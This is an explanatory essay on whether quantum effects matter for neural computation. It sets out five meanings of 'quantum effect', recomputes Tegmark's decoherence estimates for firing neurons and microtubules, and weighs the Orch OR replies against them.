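# Quantum effects in neural computation, compared with noise in transistors

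## Five ways in which a brain or a chip can depend on quantum physics

Quantum mechanics is the theory of matter and light at the scale of atoms and electrons. Brains and computer chips are made of atoms, so both obey it. Most neuroscientists nevertheless describe neurons, the brain's signalling cells, using ordinary electricity and chemistry, and leave the underlying quantum physics to chemists. A minority disagrees. The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that human mathematicians can see truths that no algorithm can reach, and he looked for the explanation in undiscovered physics related to quantum theory. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff later proposed that the process occurs in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside cells. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) discusses their proposal alongside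 two rivals. In one, the brain's electromagnetic field acts on single cells through single photons, and in the other, entangled atomic nuclei synchronise neurons.

This dispute raises two questions. Do quantum effects change what neurons compute? If so, do those effects differ in kind from the thermal and quantum noise in a silicon chip? The second question matters because even if quantum effects do change what neurons compute, that might not set brains apart from chips. Chips have quantum noise too, and few people think it gives them special powers. Both questions are hard to argue about without a definite meaning for "quantum effect", and the term currently has at least five meanings.

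### Superposition, coherence and entanglement in an electron's spin

An electron behaves like a tiny bar magnet, and physicists call this magnetism its spin. Measure the spin along a vertical axis and the result is always up or down, with nothing in between. Before the measurement the electron can be in a superposition, a quantum state that combines both alternatives:

$$|\psi\rangle = a\,|\uparrow\rangle + b\,|\downarrow\rangle$$

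The amplitudes $a$ and $b$ can be positive, negative or complex numbers, and their squared sizes give the odds: up with probability $|a|^2$, down with probability $|b|^2$. If both equal $1/\sqrt{2}$, the odds are even. Which result turns up in a given run is a matter of chance, and in the standard theory no hidden fact about the electron settles it beforehand. (Not every physicist accepts that last part. Wiseman and Eisert (2007), in *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology*, describe Bohmian mechanics, an interpretation in which particles always have definite positions and chance enters only because no observer can know those positions well enough. The results are just as unpredictable in practice and in principle.)

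Sorting electrons into up and down gives the same results for an equal superposition as for a batch in which half the electrons are up and half are down. The difference appears when the experimenter turns the apparatus on its side, so that it sorts electrons into left and right. The amplitude for "left" is $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$, which is zero when $a$ and $b$ are equal, so every electron in the superposition goes right, while the mixed batch splits evenly. Coherence is the definite phase relation between the parts of a superposition, here the plus sign joining them, that lets them cancel or reinforce one another.

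Coherence is easily lost, a process physicists call decoherence. Suppose a passing water molecule bounces off in one direction if the spin is up and in another if it is down. The surroundings now contain a record of the spin, so the cancellation stops and electrons go left as often as right. As Wiseman and Eisert explain, the superposition can then no longer be distinguished in practice from an ordinary mixture of alternatives. The main physical objection to most quantum theories of the brain is how quickly decoherence happens inside a neuron.

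Entanglement needs at least two particles. When two electrons are in the state $(|\uparrow\downarrow\rangle - |\downarrow\uparrow\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$, neither has a spin state of its own. Each is equally likely to give up or down along any axis, but the two always give opposite results when measured along the same axis. Results fixed in advance and carried by each particle could explain this, just as a pair of gloves split between two boxes always gives one left and one right. In 1964, John Bell showed that they can't explain some of the correlations that appear when the two experimenters choose different axes. On a standard score built from four combinations of axes, results fixed in this way reach at most 2, while entangled electrons can reach $2\sqrt{2}$, about 2.83. Entanglement can't be used to send a message, because each experimenter alone sees only random results.

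### How a neuron fires and how a transistor switches

A resting neuron keeps its inside about 60 millivolts below its outside, according to the medical reference work StatPearls. It does this by pumping sodium ions out and potassium ions in. Other neurons act on it at synapses, and a neuron has about a thousand of these on average. At most synapses, the sending cell releases a chemical, the neurotransmitter, which opens ion channels, protein pores in the receiving cell's membrane. If enough positive charge flows in, the voltage reaches a threshold at which other, voltage-sensitive channels open and let sodium in. The sodium raises the voltage further, which opens more of these channels, and the membrane swings to about +40 millivolts. Then the sodium channels shut, potassium flows out and the voltage falls. This all-or-nothing event travels along the cell's output fibre to the next synapses,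 where it can trigger the release of more transmitter.

The type of transistor that does most of the switching in chips has three main terminals: a source, a drain, and a gate that sits between them on a thin insulating layer. With no voltage on the gate, almost no current flows from source to drain. A gate voltage above a certain threshold attracts electrons to the silicon surface beneath the gate, where they form a conducting path. Digital circuits represent 1 as a high voltage and 0 as a low one, and combine these switches to perform logical operations.

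Neurons and transistors both use a voltage to control a flow of charge, and both have a threshold. Neither description involves superposition, but researchers disagree about whether the neuron's description is complete.

### The five claims

Someone who calls a brain or a chip "quantum" may be making any of these claims:

1. Material dependence: the system works only because its chemistry or solid-state physics is quantum.
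2. Quantum randomness: chance events of quantum origin alter the system's output.
3. Functional coherence: coherence in a molecule or spin changes what a component does.
4. Quantum computation: the system processes information by controlled superposition and entanglement of many parts.
5. Non-computable collapse: superpositions in the system end by a physical process that no algorithm can reproduce.

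Material dependence holds for the transistor. Electrons in a silicon crystal behave as waves, and the regular lattice allows those waves only certain ranges of energy, called bands, with a gap between them. Because electrons cannot share a state, they fill the lower band completely, and a full band carries no net current. Pure silicon therefore hardly conducts, and a little phosphorus or boron, or a voltage on a gate, can change its behaviour greatly. Classical physics cannot explain the gap. Olle Eriksson, who chaired the physics committee for the 2025 Nobel Prize, called quantum mechanics "the foundation of all digital technology", which is true in the sense of material dependence.

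The other four claims fail for the same device. A processor that adds 2 and 2 gets 4 every time, apart from rare hardware errors, so quantum chance does not alter its output. Coherence counts as functional only if predicting how a component responds to its input requires tracking the phase of the electron waves. The bands exist only because these waves spread coherently over many atoms, but the effect on the circuit is captured by a few fixed numbers, such as the size of the gap and the threshold voltage. An engineer who has the curve of current against gate voltage can therefore design the circuit without tracking the phase. Since the logic is classical, quantum computation and non-computable collapse do not arise.

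Physicists make a similar distinction between two quantum revolutions. *Quantum Technology* distinguishes using quantum mechanics to understand what already exists from using it to engineer new quantum states. *From quantum emitters to technological platforms* (2026) puts the transistor and the laser in the first revolution, to which an ordinary laptop belongs entirely, and reserves the second for the controlled use of coherence and entanglement.

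Enzymes are a better match for the brain because they are warm, wet and biological. Some of them move a proton (a hydrogen nucleus) from one molecule to another by tunnelling. The proton's wave extends through an energy barrier that the proton could not classically climb, so the proton can appear on the far side. Chemists detect this by swapping hydrogen for deuterium, which has nearly the same chemistry and twice the mass. *Does the pressure dependence of kinetic isotope effects report usefully on dynamics* reports that the swap slows proton transfer about 55-fold in the bacterial enzyme aromatic amine dehydrogenase when it acts on tryptamine. The 2026 review *Activation and execution of lipoxygenase catalysis* gives 6.9-fold as the slowing that bond strengths alone predict, and 60- to 80-fold as the slowing measured in a soybean enzyme that removes a proton and an electron together. Even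 the 6.9-fold slowing is a quantum effect. It comes from zero-point energy, the vibrational energy that a bond keeps at absolute zero, and purely classical motion would cause very little slowing, according to *Kinetic isotope effects and how to describe them*.

The details of how enzymes promote tunnelling remain in dispute. Klinman, Miller and Richards (2025), in *A Foundational Shift in Models for Enzyme Function*, treat the hydrogen as a wave whose overlap with its destination shrinks steeply with distance. The overlap shrinks more steeply for deuterium because its wavelength is shorter. On their account, the reaction depends mainly on heat, because thermal motion of the protein has to bring the system into a rare high-energy arrangement before the hydrogen can cross.

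Material dependence holds for the enzyme, more strikingly than for the transistor. Quantum randomness holds only for single events. Chance partly decides when a given proton crosses, but billions of enzyme molecules in a vessel make the product at a steady rate. The case for functional coherence is weaker than it looks, since the effect of the wave overlap is captured in a rate constant that a biochemist can use in an ordinary equation. The enzyme does not compute by superposition of many parts, and nothing it does is beyond what an algorithm can calculate, since chemists already calculate these rates on conventional computers.

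One such calculation concerns monoamine oxidase A, an enzyme that breaks down the neurotransmitters serotonin and dopamine. In *Path Integral Calculation of the Hydrogen/Deuterium Kinetic Isotope Effect*, Brela, Prah and colleagues (2019) simulated the enzyme's reaction with benzylamine, a convenient test molecule, and found it about six times faster with hydrogen than with deuterium. Experiments had measured a ratio of 11.5, but rates depend exponentially on barrier heights, so the mismatch corresponds to a small error in energy. They concluded that tunnelling probably plays no major role in the enzyme's catalytic power, because they expect a similar ratio for the same reaction in plain water. That reaction is too slow to measure, so they could not check this. Quantum mechanics therefore affects the chemistry of mood, but this is not evidence for a quantum mind.

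### Why evidence for one claim does not carry over to the next

Evidence for one of the five claims is not necessarily a step towards establishing the others. If a laptop uses radioactive decays detected by a Geiger counter to choose the next song, quantum randomness alters its output, but there is no functional coherence anywhere in its logic. Conversely, a quantum computation does not need a random output. The Deutsch–Jozsa algorithm, a textbook example, gives its answer with certainty if the hardware is perfect.

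Popular accounts most often overlook the difference between functional coherence and quantum computation. Biologists have proposed that the magnetic compass of migrating birds relies on coherent electron spins in a protein of the eye. If that is right, the bird has a quantum sensor attached to an otherwise classical nervous system. Wiseman and Eisert point out that a computer made of many coherent parts, with no coherence between them, is no more powerful than a classical one.

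Non-computable collapse is a more remote possibility still. A conventional computer can simulate a quantum one by keeping track of all the amplitudes, which number $2^n$ for $n$ two-state parts. This soon becomes impractical as $n$ grows, but given enough time, both kinds of machine can compute exactly the same functions. Wiseman and Eisert conclude that a working quantum computer in the brain would not give Penrose the non-computability he wants, so he has to appeal to a new theory of nature. For the same reason, evidence for coherence in microtubules would do little to make his central thesis less speculative.

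Evidence of functional coherence can remove an objection to the stronger claim of quantum computation. Both would be impossible if warm tissue destroyed all coherence immediately, and a good example of coherence in a living cell would rebut that argument. Jedlicka (2017), in *Revisiting the Quantum Brain Hypothesis*, uses findings on photosynthesis and bird navigation in this way, but concedes that direct evidence from neurons outside the senses is missing. He favours a version of quantum randomness, in which the brain's unstable dynamics amplify tiny quantum fluctuations, and says explicitly that this idea does not depend on any quantum theory of consciousness.

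### What "significant" and "in kind" have to mean

For a public debate with Eisert in 2004, Wiseman humorously proposed that a quantum effect in biology is non-trivial if it would convince a biologist to take an advanced course in quantum mechanics. This is a fair test of what a biologist ought to study, but it doesn't settle what a brain computes. For example, Klinman and colleagues clearly need such a course to study their enzymes, even though the enzymes don't compute anything.

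Under one test, a quantum effect is significant to neural computation if replacing it with a classical stand-in that has the same statistics would change how likely the network is to produce some output for a given input. The stand-in must replace components one by one and run as fast as they do. Otherwise, a simulation that took a billion years would qualify, and the quantum effects in even a real quantum computer would count as insignificant.

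Substitution is a much stricter test than removal. Slowing monoamine oxidase sixfold might well keep serotonin at synapses for longer and affect the whole network, but a classical model with the correct rate already includes everything the quantum effect contributes. Quantum randomness is also replaceable. If the random opening of ion channels helps a network detect faint signals, removing the randomness would do harm, but pseudo-random numbers with the same distribution would work just as well as quantum ones. Bell's result rules out separate classical stand-ins for the full range of correlations that entanglement allows, so a network that exploited those correlations would pass the test. Quantum computation would pass wherever it was faster than every classical replacement, and non-computable collapse would pass by definition.

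Jedlicka could fairly object that this standard is too strict. He quotes the psychiatrist Jeffrey Satinover's view that quantum dynamics affects "which of many possible solutions are actually selected", and that matters to the person making the choice. Wiseman and Eisert, sceptics about nearly everything else in the field, accept a related point. They expect chaos in the brain to amplify quantum uncertainty until no observer with any technology could predict what a person will do, whereas anyone can predict a digital computer by running an identical machine on the same input. If they are right, this is a real difference between brains and digital computers. But connecting the Geiger counter to a laptop would make the laptop unpredictable too, without enabling it to solve any problem that it could not solve before.

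The phrase "differ in kind" is similarly ambiguous. Two sorts of noise can have different sources, such as radioactive decay and the thermal motion of electrons in a wire. They can differ in statistics, meaning the size and distribution of the fluctuations and whether one moment's value is correlated with the next. They can differ in role, if one system exploits its noise and the other's designers suppress it. Or the systems can differ in computing power, if the fluctuations in one let it compute something that the other cannot. A difference in one of these respects does not imply a difference in the others. For example, the signals from a Geiger counter and a warm resistor can be processed into streams of random bits that no statistical test can tell apart, even though their noise has different physical sources.

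## How long quantum superpositions last in neurons

Functional coherence and quantum computation both need a superposition to last long enough to affect something. That is hard in a neuron, where an ion collides with water molecules tens of trillions of times a second, and any collision can destroy a superposition by leaving a record of where the ion was. Much of the argument over quantum theories of the brain therefore concerns the decoherence time, which is how long a superposition lasts. Published estimates for microtubules range from about $10^{-15}$ seconds to a tenth of a second. *The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop* (Kopel, 2026) describes a twenty-five-year debate over decoherence times in the brain.

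### How the surroundings end a superposition

Suppose a sodium ion is in an equal superposition of being inside and outside a neuron, and a water molecule bounces off it. The molecule ends up in one state, $|W_{\text{in}}\rangle$, if the ion is inside, and in another, $|W_{\text{out}}\rangle$, if the ion is outside. The two particles together are then in the state

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(|\text{in}\rangle|W_{\text{in}}\rangle+|\text{out}\rangle|W_{\text{out}}\rangle\right)$$

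After the collision, the ion and the water molecule are entangled. The superposition still exists, but it is now a superposition of the pair, and an experiment on the ion alone will show interference only to the extent that the molecule's two possible states overlap. The ion keeps all of its coherence if the molecule ends up in the same state whichever state the ion is in, and none if the molecule's two states are completely distinguishable. This happens whether or not anyone observes the molecule. To restore the interference, an experimenter would have to find the molecule and everything it has hit since, then reverse every collision.

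How good a record one collision leaves depends on how far apart the two positions are. Scattering reveals a position only to within about the wavelength of the particle that scatters, which is about 0.03 nanometres for a water molecule or a sodium ion at body temperature. If collisions happen at a rate $\Lambda$, the wavelength is $\lambda$ and the two positions are $\Delta x$ apart, then after a time $t$ the coherence has shrunk to the fraction

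$$f(t)=\exp\left[-\Lambda t\left(1-e^{-\Delta x^2/2\lambda^2}\right)\right]$$

A nerve cell's membrane is about 10 nanometres thick, or more than 300 wavelengths. The inner exponential is then practically zero, $f(t)$ is $e^{-\Lambda t}$, and a single collision typically ends the superposition. If $\Delta x$ were much smaller than the wavelength, each collision would leave only a faint record and the coherence would survive many of them.

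### Tegmark's test for a quantum system

The physicist Max Tegmark (1999) applied this theory to the brain in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, published in 2000. His test compares three times. The dynamical time is how long the process being studied takes, the decoherence time is how long its superpositions last, and the dissipation time is how long the system takes to lose half of its excess energy to its surroundings. When the decoherence time is much longer than the dynamical time, superpositions can affect the process and the system is quantum. When the decoherence time is much shorter than the dynamical time, but the dissipation time is at least about as long as the dynamical time, the system is classical, like a pendulum. If the dissipation time is also much shorter than the dynamical time, the surroundings affect the system so strongly that it hardly makes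 sense to treat it as a separate system.

The test includes dissipation because people easily mistake it for decoherence. If a speck of dust in water is a billion times heavier than a water molecule, slowing it down takes about a billion collisions, since each molecule carries off only about a billionth of its momentum. But the first collision can reveal where the speck is. A process can therefore lose its coherence almost at once while losing almost no energy. Tegmark suspected that some claims about well-isolated processes in the brain had overlooked this.

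A neuron barely fits Tegmark's classical category, because it dissipates energy about as fast as it fires. He calls such systems "hyper-classical" and includes the changing memory contents of a digital computer among them.

### The calculation for a firing neuron

When a neuron fires, sodium ions flow in until the voltage across the membrane has changed by about 0.1 volts. The membrane stores charge like a capacitor, so the number of ions this takes is

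$$N=\frac{A\,\epsilon_0\,\Delta U}{q\,h}$$

where $A$ is the area of bare membrane, $h$ its thickness, $\Delta U$ the change in voltage, $q$ the charge of one ion and $\epsilon_0$ the electric constant. Tegmark took an axon (a neuron's output fibre) 10 centimetres long and 10 micrometres wide, with insulation covering all but a thousandth of its surface. That leaves about $3\times10^{-9}$ square metres bare. With a thickness of 8 nanometres, the formula gives about two million ions, and he worked with a round million. If the neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, all of these ions would be in a superposition of being inside and outside.

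Any one of them can give the superposition away. The separate factors $e^{-\Lambda t}$ multiply to $e^{-N\Lambda t}$, so a million ions lose their joint coherence a million times faster than one ion does. The collision rate $\Lambda$ equals $n\sigma v$, where $n$ is the number of surrounding particles per unit volume, $\sigma$ the target area that each one presents, and $v$ their relative speed. The decoherence time is therefore

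$$\tau=\frac{1}{N\,n\,\sigma\,v}$$

For collisions with other ions, the salt concentration in a neuron gives $n\approx10^{26}$ per cubic metre, and thermal speeds are about 300 metres per second. Two bare charges deflect each other strongly when they come within about 50 nanometres, which makes $\sigma\approx3\times10^{-15}$ square metres. Multiplying these together gives about $10^{14}$ collisions per second. One ion would lose its coherence in $10^{-14}$ seconds and a million would lose theirs in $10^{-20}$ seconds, and both figures match Tegmark's. (The ratio of ions to water molecules printed in his paper is ten times too low for the concentrations he lists, but this error favours longer coherence.)

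The 50 nanometres is the weak point in this estimate. Water reduces the force between charges by a factor of up to 80, and since $\sigma$ depends on the square of that force, collisions between ions might take 6,400 times longer to destroy the superposition. This would bring the estimate to about $10^{-16}$ seconds. However, the conclusion doesn't depend on those collisions. Water molecules are smaller targets than ions by a factor of over a thousand, but there are almost 400 times as many of them, and collisions with them also give a time of about $10^{-20}$ seconds. The electric pull of ions that don't collide would destroy the superposition in $10^{-19}$ seconds.

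A nerve impulse takes between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$ seconds, at least $10^{16}$ times as long as the superposition would last. Even if a neuron could fire by moving a single ion, the impulse would take about $10^{10}$ times as long as the superposition would last. In a real neuron, the superposition would never fully form, because it would decohere while the first few ions were crossing the membrane.

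### The calculation for microtubules

Few quantum theories of the brain need a whole neuron to be in a superposition of firing and resting. The best-known theory places its superpositions in microtubules, so Tegmark also estimated a decoherence time for these. Microtubule walls are made of a protein called tubulin, and each tubulin molecule has an electric dipole, meaning its positive and negative charges are slightly apart. In the model he used, the dipoles point one way along part of the tube and the opposite way along the rest. The boundary between the two parts, called a kink, travels along the tube. At the kink, each of the tube's 13 filaments carries 18 calcium ions, each with two elementary charges. Reversing the dipoles doubles the effect, so the kink amounts to about 940 elementary charges.

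Tegmark then supposed that the kink was in two places at once. Some defenders of quantum theories had argued that the water around a microtubule is ordered and forms part of the quantum system, so he left out collisions with water and counted only the electric pull on the nearest free ion. This pull depends on where the kink is. The ion's motion therefore becomes a record of the kink's position, and the superposition decoheres in a time of about

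$$\tau\approx\frac{a^3\sqrt{mkT}}{N\,g\,q^2\,s}$$

Here $a$ is the distance to the ion, $m$ the ion's mass, $kT$ the thermal energy, $g$ the constant in Coulomb's law, $N$ the number of elementary charges in the kink and $s$ the distance between its two positions. If $a$ is 26 nanometres and $s$ is 24 nanometres, the diameter of the tube, the formula gives about $10^{-13}$ seconds. A kink takes about $5\times10^{-7}$ seconds to cross even a short microtubule, five million times longer.

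### The reply from Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński

In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński (2002) conceded the neuron calculation. They agreed that superpositions of a neuron firing and not firing are unlikely, and said that no current quantum theory uses them. But they disputed the microtubule calculation, which they said described a model that nobody had proposed.

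The travelling kink in Tegmark's calculation comes from an earlier, entirely classical account of how energy moves along microtubules. Penrose and Hameroff's theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), instead holds that individual tubulins are in superpositions of two shapes, and that gravity eventually makes these superpositions collapse. The complaint that Tegmark modelled something other than Orch OR is therefore fair, and it is a reason to redo the calculation. Hagan and colleagues did so, using Tegmark's method with different inputs.

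| Input | Tegmark | Hagan and colleagues | Basis for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between the superposed positions | 24 nanometres | About $10^{-15}$ metres | Assumption of Orch OR |
| Electrical source | About 1,000 charges | Dipole of one tubulin | Simulation from a measured protein structure |
| Dielectric constant | 1 | 10 | Chosen value, well below that of water |
| Size of the zone without free ions | 26 nanometres | 14 nanometres, then hundreds inside a gel | Ordered water near surfaces is measured, but the wide zone is assumed |

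The first three changes lengthen the decoherence time to between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$ seconds, a gain of eight or nine orders of magnitude. The separation distance alone accounts for seven of those orders. In Orch OR, each atomic nucleus in the protein separates from itself by roughly its own width, a few femtometres (millionths of a nanometre). Hagan and colleagues chose this version over two others because it has the largest gravitational energy and would therefore collapse first. This choice may be right within the theory, but nobody has measured such a separation.

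A few femtometres is also only about the width of an atomic nucleus, and an atom is about 100,000 times wider than that, so two tubulins whose atoms differ in position by this little have practically the same shape. The reply itself mentions a movement of about a tenth of a tubulin subunit's radius, or roughly 0.2 nanometres. If the charges in the protein move that far, the decoherence time drops by a factor of about 100,000, back to about $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-9}$ seconds.

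The change from charge to dipole has better support. Hagan and colleagues pointed out that Tegmark had added up the calcium ions but ignored the many negative charges on the protein that attract them. In salty water, opposite charges gather around any exposed charge and cancel most of its pull within about a nanometre, so a dipole is a more sensible description of what is left. They took the dipole's strength from a computer simulation based on the recently measured structure of tubulin, but the simulation left out the protein's flexible tail, which carries much of its charge. They also used only the part of the dipole along the tube, 337 units out of a total of 1,714. Using the whole dipole would cut the decoherence time to about a fifth.

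The dielectric constant measures how strongly a material weakens electric forces. Tegmark left it out, reasoning that the nearest particles cause most of the decoherence and are the ones that shield more distant charges. Hagan and colleagues used a value of 10, although water's can reach 80. Including the constant is reasonable, and their value is cautious, but it changes the estimated lifetime only tenfold.

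These corrections still don't give Orch OR enough time. Penrose and Hameroff often use a collapse time of 25 milliseconds, which is 250 times as long as $10^{-4}$ seconds. To get a longer time, Hagan and colleagues proposed that actin, a protein that can form a gel inside cells, encloses bundles of microtubules in gel during a quantum computation and turns liquid afterwards to let the result out. Water between the gel and the microtubules would line up in layers and keep free ions hundreds of nanometres away. On these assumptions, they estimated that superpositions would last $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ seconds.

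Neutron measurements show several layers of ordered water on surfaces inside cells, and actin gels in neurons form and dissolve in step with neurotransmitter release. But nobody has shown that such a gel protects anything from decoherence. Ordered water molecules still move with heat, and actin is a charged protein surrounded by ions.

The reply also compares microtubules to lasers, which stay coherent at room temperature because a power supply keeps feeding them energy. The cell's metabolism might do the same for microtubules. But a laser's power supply keeps the phase of one light wave steady. It doesn't protect a superposition of two distinguishable states, which a quantum computer needs. The 2019 review *Quantum effects in the brain* describes a similar disagreement about vibrations measured in microtubules at millions of cycles per second. Critics explain these as a weak, classical form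 of energy-driven order, while Hameroff and Penrose cite them in support of their theory.

A larger problem is that the reply's formula includes the dipole of only one tubulin, while Hagan and colleagues say elsewhere that a collapse after 500 milliseconds requires about a billion. If a billion tubulins share one superposition and each disturbs its own nearby ions, the factors that reduce the coherence multiply, just as they did for the sodium ions. In this formula the coherence falls with the square of the time, so the decoherence time shrinks by a factor of about 30,000, the square root of a billion, from $10^{-4}$ seconds to about $3\times10^{-9}$ seconds. A faster collapse would need even more tubulins.

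### The objection about temperature

Hagan and colleagues also argued that the formula itself must be wrong. Because it contains $\sqrt{T}$, it predicts that cooling a microtubule would shorten its coherence and eliminate it at absolute zero, whereas engineers cool most quantum computers because cold protects coherence.

Rosa and Faber (2004), in *Quantum Models of Mind*, traced this to an approximation. The formula assumes that the nearby ion occupies a region much smaller than its distance from the microtubule. An ion's quantum spread grows as it gets colder, so the assumption fails at low enough temperatures. For those temperatures they derived another formula, in which coherence lasts longer as the temperature falls. At body temperature, the ion's minimum spread is about 0.01 nanometres, and it is 26 nanometres from the microtubule. The two lengths become equal only at about 30 millionths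 of a degree above absolute zero, so the objection does not apply to a living brain.

Tegmark's choice of spread for the ion also explains the $\sqrt{T}$ at ordinary temperatures. A wider spread causes faster decoherence, so he used the smallest one the uncertainty principle allows, to favor long-lived superpositions. That minimum shrinks as the ion warms up, so the coherence time in the formula rises with temperature. This time is only an upper limit, because a real ion in warm liquid wanders over a much larger region.

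Rosa and Faber also put the microtubule's width back into the reply's dipole formula as the distance between the superposed positions, and got $10^{-10}$ seconds. (Their table lists $10^{-16}$ for the dipole case, but the formula supports the figure in the text.) Defenders of Orch OR would reject that distance, so the result doesn't refute them, but it shows how much of the reply depends on its assumption about distance. Rosa and Faber weren't opposed to quantum theories of the mind, and suggested that ordinary decoherence, rather than gravity, ends superpositions in the brain and that this produces consciousness.

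### Estimates since then

Later work has not resolved the disagreement. *Physical Principles of Quantum Biology* (2025) cites an estimate of 1 to 100 femtoseconds for microtubules, or $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-13}$ seconds. *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation* (2025) makes a much more optimistic case for quantum computing in the brain, but it also treats a few hundred femtoseconds as too short. Its proposal depends on strong electrical interactions that make the microtubule behave like a shielded cavity, so it again relies mainly on shielding to make superpositions last.

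Dewan (2026), in *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media*, tried a different approach. Simple models of decoherence treat the surroundings as having no memory, so that each random push is independent of the one before. Real molecules take time to change direction. In Dewan's preprint, this makes coherence fall slowly at first, and the decoherence time becomes

$$\tau_{\text{dec}}=\sqrt{\tau_T\,\tau_c}$$

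where $\tau_T$ is the time without memory and $\tau_c$ is how long the surroundings' memory lasts. Dewan accepts that this doesn't rescue superpositions of firing neurons, since memory in water lasts only $10^{-14}$ to $10^{-13}$ seconds. He argues that it could matter in microtubules if memory there lasts several orders of magnitude longer.

The formula can't hold for very short memories, because it goes to zero when it should go to $\tau_T$. It also isn't clear that Tegmark's microtubule calculation needs the correction, since it already had coherence falling with the square of time. If it does, and $\tau_T$ is $10^{-13}$ seconds, the surroundings would need a memory of about six billion seconds, or 200 years, for coherence to last 25 milliseconds.

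### Whether contact with neurons must destroy coherence

Tegmark also made a broader argument, meant to cover undiscovered mechanisms. Suppose some part of the brain stays coherent for a long time. If different experiences correspond to different firing patterns, that part must communicate with neurons to affect experience. Neurons decohere constantly, so as soon as the two communicate, "everything decoheres", in his words.

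This is right about continuous communication. If a neuron's firing depends at every moment on which of two alternatives holds in the quantum part, the neuron carries a record of the alternative, as the water molecule did. No amount of insulation between the quantum part and the rest of the cell would help, because the information escapes through the neuron's firing.

The argument is too strong as a claim about every possible quantum process. Conventional electronics control a laboratory quantum computer and read out its result. The readout destroys the superposition, but only after the computation has used it. Control signals can also change a quantum bit without recording its state, because a strong microwave pulse remains almost the same after acting on the bit. A quantum part of the brain could in principle work this way, with neurons setting it up, leaving it alone and reading it at the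 end. The alternation between gel and liquid that Hagan and colleagues proposed has this structure. It is a logical answer to the argument, although the evidence for it is poor. The migrating bird's compass, if biologists are right about it, is a simpler case. Coherence between electron spins affects which chemical product forms, and the nervous system responds only to the product.

So the argument does support a narrower conclusion, that if experiences are patterns of firing, they are classical, and a long-lived quantum process could contribute to them only between readouts.

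### Whether decoherence leaves something useful behind

In *The physical basis of information flow in neural matter*, the physicist Onur Pusuluk (2026) accepts that coherence in the brain is short-lived and asks what it leaves behind. Pusuluk does not share the assumption, made by both sides of this dispute, that a quantum effect stops mattering when its coherence is gone.

Suppose two sites in a protein can each hold a proton, and they are in an entangled state that combines "both full" with "both empty" in equal parts. Decoherence removes the phase relation between these alternatives but leaves the sites correlated, so both are full half the time and both are empty the other half. If the sites were independent, each of the four combinations would occur a quarter of the time. Measuring only one site could not distinguish these cases, because it would be full half the time in both.

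Pusuluk proposes that links of this kind affect how a neuron recovers after firing. Two neurons could have the same voltage, temperature and ion concentrations, yet one might be ready to fire again sooner because of correlations that those measurements don't detect. He draws on his earlier model, in which an enzyme and the molecule it acts on share protons through hydrogen bonds. The modelled reaction remained favourable after the quantum correlations had turned into classical ones, and he concludes that fast decoherence may sometimes be more useful than slow.

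Pusuluk's proposal does not require coherence to last, and he says he is not claiming long-lived, large-scale coherence in the brain. He allows that both quantum and classical correlations could influence the recovering neuron, but the quantum ones can be brief because the classical correlations they leave behind can carry the effect further. The proposal would therefore be unaffected even if all of Tegmark's numbers were correct.

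Pusuluk's proposal has other problems. Sutter's *New Quantum Brain Theory Suggests Neurons May Hide Invisible Information* notes that the paper is a preprint without data, and that neuroscientists can already explain different recovery times by differences in channels, ion gradients and pumps. Pusuluk calls the idea a falsifiable scenario, not an established mechanism. Heat scrambles classical correlations as well as quantum ones, and a correlation between a few protons would have to survive for milliseconds to affect recovery. Ordinary chemistry also produces correlations, for example when a protein changes shape and shifts two sites together, so finding a hidden correlation in a neuron wouldn't show that it began as entanglement. Even if it had begun that way, a classical simulation that tracked the sites jointly would reproduce the effect of the remaining classical correlation.

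### What short decoherence times do not rule out

Tegmark's calculations are about charges that move nanometres. The spin of an atomic nucleus interacts far more weakly with its surroundings than these charges do, and some nuclei hardly respond to electric fields. Kopel cites estimates by the physicist Matthew Fisher that a phosphorus nucleus stays coherent for about a second in solution and about a day inside a particular calcium phosphate cluster. Coherence times that long would easily pass the three-timescale test, but they don't show that a neuron could use the spins.

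Coherence can also last long enough to affect very fast processes. *Physical Principles of Quantum Biology* gives decoherence times of up to 100 femtoseconds for the molecules that capture light in photosynthesis. The light-sensitive pigment in the retina changes shape in about 200 femtoseconds, so coherence could last through part of that change. Such effects end long before a nerve impulse starts, and they can influence the rest of the brain only through the chemical product they leave.

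Quantum randomness requires no minimum coherence time. Decoherence makes a superposition of "channel open" and "channel closed" behave like one or the other, with definite probabilities, but it doesn't determine which. For this reason, Tegmark accepted that a simulated brain might need a random number generator.

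## What quantum computation requires, and whether thought shows signs of it

A theory that the brain performs quantum computation has to include much more than a long decoherence time. The hydrogen nuclei in a glass of water can keep their spins coherent for more than a second without computing anything.

### What a quantum computer needs besides coherence

The basic unit of a quantum computer is the qubit, a two-state system such as an electron's spin. A set of $n$ qubits has $2^n$ amplitudes, one for each possible answer. Trying every answer at once, as quantum computers are often said to do, would be no better than guessing, because reading the qubits gives only one answer, at random. A quantum algorithm has to use a precise sequence of operations on particular qubits to make the amplitudes for wrong answers cancel and those for right answers reinforce each other.

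The physicist David DiVincenzo listed the hardware requirements for quantum computation in 2000. *Scalable logical qubits* (Troyer, Nayak and Martinis, 2026) gives a stricter version for machines that correct their own errors. Such a machine has to put its qubits into a known starting state, store them, make chosen ones interact, and read them out. It also has to use earlier readings to adjust later operations while the computation is running.

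A quantum theory of the brain has to explain how the brain meets each of these requirements. If tubulins are the qubits, the brain needs some way to reset them, to make two of them interact without disturbing the rest, and to turn the result into a change in firing. Evidence of coherence in microtubules would not show that the brain can do any of these things.

### Error correction in engineered machines

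In 2024, the best quantum computers with many qubits made an error in about one in a thousand two-qubit operations. At that rate, a run of 1,000 operations finishes without an error 37% of the time, and a run of 10,000 does so about once in 22,000 attempts. Useful algorithms need billions of operations. Troyer and colleagues expect quantum computers to become useful at around 100 qubits with error rates of about $10^{-10}$, and they say large chemistry and code-breaking problems need over 1,000 qubits with error rates of $10^{-15}$ or better.

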